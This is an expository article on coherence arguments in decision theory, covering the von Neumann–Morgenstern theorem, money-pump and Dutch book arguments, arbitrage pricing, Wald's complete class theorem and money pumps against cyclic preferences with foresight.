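# Coherence arguments for expected-utility agents: money pumps, Dutch books and the comparison with free energy

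## Preferences, expected utility and exploitation

A coherence argument is an argument that an agent's preferences or beliefs should obey certain rules because an agent who breaks them will, in some situation, accept a series of steps that ends in an avoidable loss. Such arguments belong to decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. The philosopher Frank Ramsey used one about degrees of belief in the 1920s. The usual conclusion is that a rational agent acts as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Economists have used this idea to model how people behave, philosophers to set a standard for how people should behave, and some writers on artificial intelligence to predict what advanced systems will be like.

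*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells the best-known example, which comes from a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. A scholar holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, to A because it pays much more. But she prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C, and A to B, because in each case the title is better and the pay only a little lower. A dean who knows her preferences charges her $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. She agrees to each swap and ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can then repeat the cycle.

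### Preferences and prospects

In this literature, an outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. A prospect, or lottery, is a probability distribution over outcomes. A coin toss for a bicycle is a prospect, and so is getting a bicycle for certain, which assigns probability 1 to a single outcome.

The basic relation between prospects is weak preference. X ≿ Y means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and three further relations follow by definition:

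- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: the agent weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X.
- Indifference, X ~ Y: the agent weakly prefers each to the other.
- A preferential gap, X ∥ Y: the agent weakly prefers neither to the other.

An agent has no strict preference in either indifference or a gap, but the two differ in how they respond to a small change. A souring of X, written X⁻, is a prospect that is certainly worse than X in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, such as an apple minus a penny. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange will take the orange once the apple costs her a penny, while someone with a gap between them may still prefer neither. Gustafsson treats this resistance to at least some sourings as part of what "gap" means, because a gap that closed at the loss of any penny would make no practical difference.

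How seriously to take gaps in an agent's preferences depends partly on what a preference is. Many economists hold that preferences are just dispositions to choose. On that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), gaps cannot arise, because the agent always has to choose something. Most philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and a person can lack such a judgement. But gaps may be possible even on the economists' view. Suppose a shopper sometimes picks an apple and sometimes an orange, and keeps doing so after the price of the apple rises by a penny. An indifferent shopper would then always pick the orange.

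A strategy, meaning a whole course of action, is dominated if it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The scholar's three swaps form a dominated strategy, because keeping contract A would have left her with the same job and $60 more. Exploitation is the narrower case in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free by turning down every offer, even though it knew in advance which offers were coming. A money pump is a series of offers that leads to exploitation.

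### The four axioms and the theorem

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences over prospects fit the expected-utility picture exactly when they satisfy a list of axioms. Later writers have stated these axioms in several slightly different forms. Gustafsson uses the form below, where pX + (1−p)Z stands for the prospect of getting X with probability p and Z otherwise.

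- **Completeness.** For any two prospects, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other: X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. This rules out gaps.
- **Transitivity.** If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- **Independence.** Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
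- **Continuity.** If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. That is, there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.

All four axioms have critics. Completeness requires an agent to be able to rank any two options, but reason may not demand this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Continuity implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for a gain of $10. Many people deny that they would accept any such chance, yet they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. Many people also violate Independence when one of the options is a sure thing, although the axiom sounds harmless in the abstract.

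The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that for all prospects X and Y

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)·u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X and the sum runs over all outcomes. In this form the theorem covers prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. It also treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities.

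The difficult half of the proof constructs u from the preferences. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and take the best and the worst of them. The axioms guarantee that each outcome o has a probability u(o) at which the agent is indifferent between getting o for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability u(o) and the worst otherwise. Now take any prospect and replace each of its outcomes with the matching gamble. By Independence, the agent is indifferent between the original prospect and the result. The result is a lottery between the best outcome and the worst, and its total chance of the best is the sum of p(o)·u(o), which is the expected utility of the original prospect. The agent prefers whichever of two such lotteries has the larger chance of the best outcome, so it ranks prospects by expected utility.

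The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4·1 + 1/4·0 = 0.75. A lottery with an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.5, so she should choose Bangkok instead. If the chance of Cardiff rises to 80 per cent, the lottery's expected utility is 0.8, so she should take it.

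The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, then Bangkok is 4, the even chance is 3 and the 80 per cent chance is 4.2, and every comparison is the same as before. The second scale is the first multiplied by 4, plus 1. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, the other functions that represent them are exactly those of the form a·u + b with a positive. We can choose the unit and the zero point freely, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Comparing lotteries by their averages requires more than an ordering of the prizes. Suppose one even-chance lottery has prizes numbered 2 and 4, and another has prizes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first lottery ranks higher. Changing the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the prizes unchanged but raises the second lottery's average to 5, so the second now ranks higher.

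Utility in this sense summarises an agent's preferences. An agent can satisfy the theorem's conditions without calculating an expectation or feeling anything that corresponds to u. The numbers also cannot be compared between people. Two travellers might rank three cities identically, with Cardiff first, even though one would be thrilled to go there and the other finds all three dull.

### From a theorem to a verdict

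Discussions of coherence often run together a theorem, an argument from loss, and a conclusion about what agents should or will be like.

The theorem is a representation theorem, which means it shows that preferences of a certain form have a certain numerical description. It contains nothing about trades, losses or rationality. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a machine-verified proof in the proof assistant Lean 4, and *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) gives one in Isabelle, but verifying the proof can't establish whether anyone should obey the axioms. According to the *Decision Theory* entry at Encyclopedia.com, defenders of expected utility lay down axioms, argue that rationality requires them, and then prove that any preferences obeying them have the desired form. The controversy is about the argument that rationality requires the axioms.

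A money-pump argument derives a loss from preferences that break an axiom, using assumptions about how the agent chooses. Those assumptions matter in the scholar's case. She lost $60 because she took each offer as if it were the only one. Had she known that all three were coming, she could have seen that swapping C for B would lead her to pay again for A. She would have stopped at C, having paid $20 for a contract she prefers to her original one. If she did not know, the dean profited from better information, and her loss need not reflect badly on her preferences. Gustafsson therefore rejects the familiar version of the argument and designs other sequences of offers that exploit even an agent who knows everything in advance.

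Gustafsson's arguments assume an agent whose preferences stay fixed throughout, who predicts her later choices and takes them into account (backward induction), and who decides at each point based only on what she can still reach (decision-tree separability). An agent who chooses differently, for instance by making a plan at the start and keeping to it, may violate an axiom without losing anything. Gustafsson's case for Completeness uses none of the other axioms. His case for Transitivity assumes Completeness, his case for Independence assumes both, and his case for Continuity, which he describes as only almost a money-pump argument, assumes all three. If the case for Completeness fails, the other arguments do not apply as they stand to an agent with incomplete preferences. Dutch-book arguments have the same general structure but use degrees of belief instead of preferences and bets instead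 of swaps.

Even if an argument of this kind shows that certain preferences lead to exploitation in some possible situation, calling them irrational requires further premises. Gustafsson supplies two. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. The second is that preferences that would force an agent into irrationality in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation, including those where nobody is offering trades. His reason is that being rational should not be a matter of luck. This answers the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's objection that an agent may think it very unlikely to ever meet a money pump. Gustafsson can agree, because he does not claim that exploitable preferences have bad effects.

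Only someone making a claim about rationality can give that reply. Expected utility theory is also used to describe how people actually decide, a use that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes from the normative one. Anyone who predicts that capable people, firms or machines will not have exploitable preferences needs to know how often exploitation occurs, how large the losses are, and whether learning, competition or training would remove the preferences responsible, because a merely hypothetical exploiter puts no pressure on anyone to change. Some writers on AI speak of "coherence theorems" by which expected utility follows directly from the avoidance of loss, and their critics reply that no such theorem exists.

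### What counts as a loss

A money pump need not use money. Gustafsson points out that losing money is not irrational for an agent that does not care about having more of it. The agent can lose time, comfort, food or anything else it values, provided that it is willing to give up a little of it to get what it prefers. Gustafsson defends this willingness as a requirement in its own right, on the grounds that an agent that prefers X to Y does so by some margin and so still prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y. Without this requirement, an agent could escape every pump by refusing to give up anything to get what it prefers. If the agent cares only about things that come in indivisible units, it can instead accept a small probability of losing one.

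The argument doesn't need the dean either. A hiker might prefer camping in the wood to camping by the lake, the ridge to the wood, and the lake to the ridge, each by enough to be worth an hour's walk. She could then walk a full circuit and camp where she began, having lost three hours of daylight without anyone profiting.

The baseline for measuring the loss does matter. The scholar ends up with less than she had, and if the dean repeats the cycle she will eventually have nothing left to pay with. Someone who leaves a ten-dollar bill on the pavement also follows a dominated strategy, but she is no poorer than before. Gustafsson counts only the first kind of failure as evidence of irrationality. He has in mind an exploiter who offers larger and larger sums in an endless series. The agent may stop after accepting any offer and keep the money, but an agent who never stops must return all of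 it and pay something extra. Stopping after any offer is worse than stopping after the next, and never stopping is worst of all. Every strategy is therefore dominated, even for an agent whose only preference is for more money over less, although the agent can avoid exploitation by stopping after any offer. If passing up a sure gain were a mark of irrationality, the argument would wrongly count this agent as irrational.

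The narrower standard permits some dominated strategies. An agent might start with A and end with a soured version of B, although it could have had B itself. Gustafsson does not class this as exploitation, because the other party had to give up B to get the payment and the agent may prefer the soured B to A. The endless series may not justify this leniency. With finitely many choices and options, at least one strategy is always undominated, and an expected-utility agent who looks ahead will follow one. A critic could therefore treat dominated strategies as a sign of irrationality only in finite problems. More preferences would then count as defective, including some incomplete ones that never lead the agent to pay for what it already had.

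## Dutch books: sure losses and the rules of probability

In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the probabilities in each lottery are given. In most real choices they are not, so an agent has to weigh the possible outcomes by her degree of confidence in each, which philosophers call her credence. A Dutch book argument aims to show that credences should obey the rules of probability, because an agent whose credences break them will consider a set of bets fair even though together they lose money whatever happens.

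Ramsey mentioned the idea briefly in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937, identifying a person's credences with the prices at which she would bet. The origin of the name "Dutch book" is unclear. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Alan Hájek finds it in print by 1955 and doubts the story that it refers to shrewd Dutch merchants of the seventeenth century.

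### A sure loss on the weather

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. The argument assumes that an agent with credence 0.6 in rain values this ticket at $0.60 and will either buy or sell it at that price. Suppose she also has credence 0.6 that it will not rain. She will then pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain, so a bookie who knows no more about the weather than she does can sell her both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them will pay out, so she gets back $1.00 and loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, the bookie would instead buy the two tickets from her for $0.80 and collect $1.00.

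There is a similar book against anyone who breaks one of the basic rules of probability:

- **Non-negativity.** No credence is below 0. An agent with a price of −$0.10 for a ticket would pay someone $0.10 to take it, and might then owe the prize as well.
- **Normalization.** A tautology has credence 1. An agent with credence 0.9 in "it will rain or it won't" would sell for $0.90 a ticket on which she is certain to owe $1.
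- **Additivity.** If A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in each. Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 that the red team will win the league, 0.2 that the blue team will, and 0.6 that one of them will. She sells the two separate tickets for $0.50 in total and buys the joint ticket for $0.60. The payouts then cancel, and she has lost $0.10.

These losses are a reason to obey the rules only if agents who obey them can avoid sure losses. Hájek illustrates this with death, which is no reason to obey a rule because it happens to people whether or not they obey. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the rules.

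### The theorem and its geometry

With finitely many possibilities, both results are parts of one theorem. Number the possible states of the world 1 to n, and the propositions on which the agent will bet 1 to m. Let v_ij be 1 if proposition j is true in state i and 0 if it is false. Let q_j be her price for a $1 ticket on proposition j, and let s_j be the number of those tickets she buys, with a negative number meaning that she sells. In state i her net result is

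Σ_j s_j·(v_ij − q_j).

Then either some probability function p over the states reproduces all her prices, so that q_j = Σ_i p_i·v_ij for every j, or some choice of stakes s_j gives her a net loss in every state, but not both.

The two cannot both hold. If p reproduces her prices, the average payout of each ticket over the states, weighted by p, is its price. Her average net result is therefore zero for any stakes. A loss in every state would make that average negative, so no set of stakes guarantees a loss.

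The other half uses geometry. Each state can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the payouts of the m tickets in that state. The price lists that some probability function reproduces are exactly the weighted averages of these points, and they form a convex shape. If the agent's price list q lies outside this shape, a flat surface, or hyperplane, separates q from the shape. The point c of the shape nearest to q determines one such hyperplane. With stakes s = q − c, the agent loses at least the squared distance between q and c in every state.

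In the rain example there are two states, with payouts (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the convex shape is the line segment between them. The agent's prices, (0.6, 0.6), lie off the segment, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The difference is (0.1, 0.1), so she buys a tenth of each ticket and loses $0.02. If she buys one whole ticket of each kind, she loses the original $0.20. The distance between an agent's prices and the shape is also a starting point for measuring how incoherent the agent is.

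### Prices in a market

The proof does not depend on tickets paying 0 or 1, so it also applies to shares, bonds and options. Suppose traders can borrow without interest, and a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 tomorrow. An option pays $15 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. The share's expected value equals its current price only if the probability of a rise is 1/3, because 1/3·120 + 2/3·90 = 100. At that probability the option is worth 1/3·15 = $5.

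If the option sells for $7 instead, a trader can sell one, borrow $45, and spend the loan and $5 of the proceeds on half a share. If the share rises, her half is worth $60, which covers the loan and the $15 she owes on the option. If it falls, her half is worth $45, which covers the loan. She keeps the remaining $2 either way. A set of trades that yields a profit without risk or net outlay is called an arbitrage.

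Economists call the general result the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. In a market with finitely many states and no trading costs, there is no arbitrage if and only if some probability function gives every state a positive probability and makes each price equal to the expected payoff, discounted for interest. The probabilities must be positive because a free ticket that might pay and can never lose money also counts as an arbitrage. This requirement makes the result slightly stronger than the Dutch book theorem.

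The probabilities implied by the prices need not match anybody's beliefs. Every trader might think the share has a 60 per cent chance of rising and still pay only $100 for it, because she dislikes risk. The absence of arbitrage shows only that the prices are consistent with one another, while de Finetti's argument is meant to establish a stronger conclusion about an agent's credences.

Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, uses the tools of asset pricing to extend coherence from beliefs to choices. One function values actions in advance, and another values their consequences. The two are coherent if the advance value of one weighted bundle of actions is at least as high as another's whenever the first bundle's consequences are at least as good in every state. Under a mild assumption about which actions are available, coherence holds exactly when the advance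 value of an action is its expected utility under some probability function, plus a term that is zero whenever the utilities of its consequences are bounded. Cassese takes both value functions as given, so the result doesn't explain why an agent should have them.

### Bets placed at different times

The rules so far concern an agent's credences at one time. Another rule, conditionalization, governs how they should change. It requires an agent who learns only E to adopt her earlier conditional probability P(H given E) as her new credence in H. P(H given E) is P(H and E) divided by P(E). David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument for this rule, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973.

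Suppose P(E) = 0.5 and P(H given E) = 0.6, but the agent plans to have credence 0.5 in H if she learns E. The bookie proceeds as follows:

1. He sells her a conditional bet for $0.60. It pays $1 if E and H are both true and nothing if E is true and H is false, and he refunds the price if E is false.
2. He offers a side bet at even odds, in which she stakes $0.05 on E.
3. If E turns out to be true, he buys the first bet back for $0.50, which is now her price for it.

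| | E false | E and H true | E true, H false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet | $0 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Sale back to the bookie | none | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Side bet on E | −$0.05 | +$0.05 | +$0.05 |
| Total | −$0.05 | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |

Each bet is fair by her credences at the time she makes it. She loses $0.10 on the conditional bet and its resale if E is true, and nothing otherwise. The side bet makes her total loss the same in both cases. In general, her loss is the gap between P(H given E) and her planned credence, multiplied by P(E). If her planned credence is too high instead of too low, the bookie reverses all the bets. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent who plans to conditionalize is safe from books of this kind.

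The same geometry underlies a result in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024). Hellman and Pintér start with the credences an agent would have after each possible piece of evidence and ask which earlier credences fit them. They conclude that either the earlier credences are a weighted average of the later ones or a money pump exists. Their written proof shows only that these two cases can't both hold, but the separation argument above shows that at least one must.

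In one example there are three states, and the agent will learn only whether the third is true. Her credences today are 0.1, 0 and 0.9. If she learns that the third state is false, her credences in the first and second will be 0.9 and 0.1. Today she would pay up to $0.10 for a bet that wins $1 in the first state and costs her $9 in the second. If she later rules out the third state, the bet's expected value will be 0.9·1 − 0.1·9 = 0, so she will give it back for nothing. If the third state is true, the bet pays nothing, so she loses what she paid in every case.

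These arguments support less than the full rule of conditionalization. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookie must know in advance how the agent will depart from the rule, since otherwise he cannot tell which side of each bet to take. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the argument therefore counts against adopting a different rule beforehand, but not against an agent who simply changes her mind on learning E. Hájek replies that a bookie could still place the right bets by luck and guarantee her loss. The theorems also depend on what the agent might learn, according to the abstract of a 2019 paper by Dmitri Gallow on PhilArchive. In the standard version, the agent will learn exactly one of a fixed list of mutually exclusive pieces of evidence.

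An agent who foresees that she will sell the conditional bet back at a loss may also be able to avoid the loss by refusing to buy the bet. Patrick Maher developed this objection from an argument by Isaac Levi. Skyrms replied with a version in which the bookie makes her lose anyway, and Maher answered that accepting a sure loss is irrational only if a better option is available.

Another diachronic Dutch book supports a much less plausible rule. Van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires an agent's present credence in a proposition, conditional on her later having credence r in it, to be r. William Talbott's counterexample is a woman who ate spaghetti last night and is nearly certain of it. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, and she expects that in a year she will have forgotten this dinner and have credence 0.1 that it was spaghetti. Reflection requires her present credence, conditional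 on that later credence, to be 0.1. She is right to ignore this requirement, even though a bookie could then construct a book against her. A sure loss from bets made at different times therefore does not by itself show that her present beliefs are irrational.

### Wald's theorem about whole policies

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald applied this geometry to policies, meaning rules that specify what to do for each piece of data that might arrive. Consider a commuter who hears a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the day turns out wet or dry. Carrying an umbrella costs her 1 unit, and getting wet costs her 4. Her average losses are:

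| Policy | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry the umbrella | 1 | 1 |
| Follow the forecast | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Never carry it | 4 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each morning | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Following the forecast is better than tossing a coin whether or not it rains, so the coin policy is dominated. None of the other three policies dominates another, and each has the lowest expected loss for some prior probability of rain. Never carrying the umbrella is best when that probability is below 1/13, following the forecast is best between 1/13 and 4/7, and always carrying it is best above 4/7.

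Wald's complete class theorem generalises this pattern. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its average losses in the different states. If the agent can randomise between policies, the available points form a convex set. If a policy is undominated, no available point has a smaller loss in every state, so a hyperplane separates the available set from the region of points that do. The hyperplane assigns a weight to each state, and no weight is negative because the region extends indefinitely towards smaller losses. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior probability distribution, and the undominated policy minimises expected loss under that prior.

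The argument applies when there are finitely many states and the agent can randomise. If the set of available losses also has a lower limit in every state and includes its boundary, then every policy that isn't best under any prior is dominated by one that is best under some prior. Statisticians call the policies that are best under some prior a complete class, because an agent loses nothing by considering only those. With infinitely many states, the result requires further conditions, and sometimes the class must also include limits of optimal policies. A policy that is best under some prior can still be dominated if that prior gives a state zero weight.

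The theorem takes as given the loss function and the probability of each piece of data in each state. It also averages losses over the data, so it already assumes expected value within a state. It does not show that the prior represents the agent's beliefs. Doubling all the losses in rainy weather and halving the weight on rain relative to dry weather leaves every choice the same. An observer therefore cannot recover the agent's beliefs from her policy without already knowing how much she minds each outcome.

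### From a lost bet to a defect in belief

The mathematics of Dutch books is not in dispute. Critics question the assumptions that connect credences to bets and losses to irrationality.

The Dutch book argument assumes that the price an agent would pay for a ticket reveals her credence. But someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may accept poor odds for a chance of getting it, so her price exceeds her credence. De Finetti proposed keeping the stakes small, but Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother with small bets. The bets could pay in utility instead of money. Hájek objects that the Dutch book would then add little, because utility is usually defined through a representation theorem, and Ramsey's version already uses the agent's preferences to derive credences that obey the rules of probability.

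Most Dutch books also rely on the assumption that bets that are fair individually are fair together, which Hájek calls the package principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who has $4 and needs $2 for his bus fare. He might accept either of two $2 bets, but not both. Stating the stakes in utility instead of money removes the problem only if the utility of the prizes together equals the sum of their separate utilities. Placing one bet can also change how confident someone is of winning another. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, while knowing that she hates him betting on politics. Betting on Labour lowers his confidence that she is in a good mood.

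The package principle is even less plausible for infinite sets of bets. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any number of pieces, but she must leave the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Eating any given piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others, but eating them all is a disaster. This matters for countable additivity, which extends the additivity rule to infinite lists of possibilities, because the Dutch book argument for it requires infinitely many bets. De Finetti rejected countable additivity as a requirement of rationality, although it has a Dutch book argument of the same form as his own. Wald's theorem avoids the package principle by comparing whole policies, but it assumes a loss function that already reflects how outcomes combine.

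Even if the bets are fair together, an incoherent agent may never meet a bookie, and she can refuse to bet if she does. De Finetti also described a game in which she cannot refuse. She must announce her prices, and an opponent then chooses the stakes and which side of each bet she takes. Incoherent prices expose her to a sure loss, but the best price to announce may differ from her credence. Suppose she knows that a formula is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but has no idea which. A credence of 0.5 seems reasonable, yet a price of $0.50 exposes her to a sure loss, while a price of $0 or $1 gives her some chance of avoiding one.

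Hájek has also argued that an agent whose prices break the rules of probability could make a sure gain as well as a sure loss. If she prices each weather ticket at $0.60, a generous bookie could buy both from her for $1.20. She would owe exactly $1.00 and gain $0.20 for certain. No set of bets at coherent prices can guarantee a gain or a loss. If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to obey the rules of probability, the possibility of a sure gain seems to be an equally good reason to break them. Hájek calls this the Czech Book argument.

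His own repair starts by noting that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. An agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would also sell the two tickets at $0.60 each and make the same $0.20. Once we count favourable bets, a generous bookie can offer anyone a sure gain, but only incoherent agents will accept a sure loss. This restores the asymmetry, though it does not show that an agent surrounded by generous bookies would be foolish to stay incoherent.

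Following Ramsey, Skyrms treats the sure loss as a dramatic way of exposing an inconsistency in how the agent evaluates her options. The two weather tickets together are worth exactly $1, and the agent would presumably pay $1 for a single ticket that pays $1 whatever the weather. Yet she pays $1.20 for the same payoff when it comes as two tickets. Her valuation depends on how the option is described, which Brad Armendt calls "divided-mind inconsistency". She is inconsistent in this way whether or not a bookie offers her the tickets.

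This answers the objections about refusing bets and generous bookies, but it still relies on the package principle. If the agent may value two tickets together at more or less than the sum of their separate values, she need not be inconsistent. The argument also locates the fault in her valuations. David Christensen objects that being more confident in P than in "P or Q" looks like a mistake about P and Q, whatever the agent wants. He compares a practical penalty for incoherence to a police force that tortures anyone who violates probability theory, which would give people a reason to comply without showing that their beliefs were faulty.

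Pettigrew's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) accepts the connection between credences and action. It argues that because credences guide decisions, we can judge them by the decisions they would lead to, and that credences that break the rules of probability will always guide action badly in some way. On this approach, a sure gain in one situation does not excuse a sure loss in another, because credences should not lead to a sure loss in either. The approach is convincing to the extent that the purpose of credences is to guide action. Christensen's later version of the argument tries to isolate the beliefs by considering an agent who values only money, and values every dollar equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that even this agent's losses come from her beliefs combined with those preferences.

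The normalization rule is the hardest to defend as a requirement on real people. It requires full confidence in every tautology, and stronger versions require it in every logical truth. Suppose a student is 90 per cent confident in a theorem she has not yet proved. She would sell for $0.90 a ticket that pays $1 if the theorem is true, and so would be certain to lose $0.10. Yet she may be responding sensibly to her evidence, and she need not have given the same thing two different values. Hájek specifies that the argument concerns an ideal agent who knows all the truths of logic. Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, is meant for agents who have to work those truths out. It replaces immunity to every sure loss with a weaker standard.

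## Cyclic and intransitive preferences

Money-pump arguments concern an agent's preferences, whereas Dutch book arguments concern her beliefs. The best-known money-pump arguments are about cyclic preferences, where she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Ordinary ways of comparing things can produce a cycle. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, she prefers the one with less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and prefers three. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, retells Schumm's example of three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, each holding a red, a blue and a green ball. Any two boxes look alike in two of the colours, and one box is nicer in the remaining colour. A shopper could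 prefer the second box to the first for its blue ball, the third to the second for its green ball, and the first to the third for its red ball. None of these comparisons looks like a mistake, so calling her preferences irrational requires an argument.

### The dean's offers and foresight

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes told the story of the scholar and the dean in 1955. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014) treats it as the first appearance of the money-pump argument against cyclic preferences. Gustafsson, who notes that they credited the example to Norman Dalkey, is less sure that they meant to show the scholar paying for what she could have kept. They may have meant only that she would regret choosing any of the three contracts, because she would always prefer one of the others. The term "money pump" dates from 1965.

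Contract A is again the full professorship, B the associate professorship, and C the assistant professorship, which pays best. She starts with A. For simplicity, suppose the dean charges $20 for the last swap and nothing for the others. A⁻ is contract A with $20 less money. She still prefers A⁻ to B, and she prefers C to A⁻.

The dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A⁻, and he stops as soon as she refuses. If she treats each offer as the only one she will ever get, she accepts all three. If she knows the whole sequence in advance, she can use backward induction, working out her last choice first:

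- **Third offer.** She prefers A⁻ to B, so she would accept.
- **Second offer.** Accepting would therefore leave her with A⁻, and refusing would leave her with C. She prefers C, so she would refuse.
- **First offer.** Accepting would leave her with C, and refusing would leave her with A. She prefers C, so she accepts.

She ends up with C and pays nothing. Rabinowicz shows that an agent who reasons this way never completes a circuit, however many options the cycle contains, even if every swap costs money. If she foresaw completing one, she would also see that she could stop earlier with the same option and more money.

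### A dean who repeats his offers

Foresight protects her here because refusing an offer ends the trading. In 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump in which refusing doesn't end it. The dean makes three offers whatever she does, and if she refuses one he makes it again. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2014) tells the same story about an ice-cream seller and a customer called Jones. Refusing the first deal doesn't guarantee that Jones keeps her vanilla, because she might accept a later deal.

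Seven choices could come up in the scholar's case. The table gives the contract she would end up with after each answer, assuming she chooses by her preferences from then on. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) uses this version, in which only the swap from B to A costs money.

| Choice | Her earlier answers | Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
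|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A for C | A⁻ | B |
| 2 | yes | C for B | A⁻ | B |
| 3 | no | A for C | B | C |
| 4 | yes, yes | B for A⁻ | A⁻ | B |
| 5 | yes, no | C for B | B | C |
| 6 | no, yes | C for B | B | C |
| 7 | no, no | A for C | C | A |

In every row she prefers the result of accepting, so she accepts all three offers. She pays $20 for the contract she started with, even though she foresaw the whole sequence.

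Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens with longer cycles and any number of rounds, even with a fee for every swap, provided that the fees never grow large enough to reverse a preference. The agent accepts the last offer because she prefers what she gets and no more offers will follow. At any earlier offer, she predicts that she will accept all the remaining ones, so accepting now will leave her one step further round the cycle at the end than refusing would. She accepts these offers too, because she prefers each option in the cycle to the one before it.

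### Trusting oneself after a mistake

The table assumes that she would choose rationally at all seven points and would keep expecting to do so. But if backward induction is right, a rational agent never reaches choice 3, because she gets there only by refusing an offer she should have accepted. An agent who did reach it would have some evidence that she does not always choose rationally.

This doubt can stop the pump. Gustafsson considers an agent who predicts that if she accepted the first offer, she would then make mistakes, refusing B twice and ending up with C, whereas if she refused it, she would choose well and end up with B. She prefers B to C, so she refuses. Given these predictions, accepting would have been irrational, so she expects to make mistakes only after an irrational move, and it is hard to say that this expectation is irrational. She still gives up A for B, which she likes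 less, but she does not pay for anything she could have kept.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed the Upfront Money Pump to avoid this problem. The scholar again starts with A, and the dean tells her that he will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. She can pay him $20 to go away, which leaves her with A⁻.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C.

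She would take C at the third offer because she prefers it to A. She would take B at the second offer because she prefers it to C, which she would end up with if she refused. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with B. She prefers A⁻ to B, so she pays the dean $20 and keeps the contract she already had.

Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the trading, so a proof need not assume that she would stay rational after an irrational choice. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. Then she is still rational, and still trusts herself, when she hears the second. Suppose that refusing the second is rational too. Then she can expect to choose rationally at the third offer and take C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer is not rational, and she would take B. She can work this out at the start, and she prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing the first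 offer is not rational either. This contradicts the first supposition.

The same proof does not work for the repeated offers. It would have to show that accepting the first offer leads to A⁻, which requires her to choose rationally after accepting. But whether accepting is rational is what is in question.

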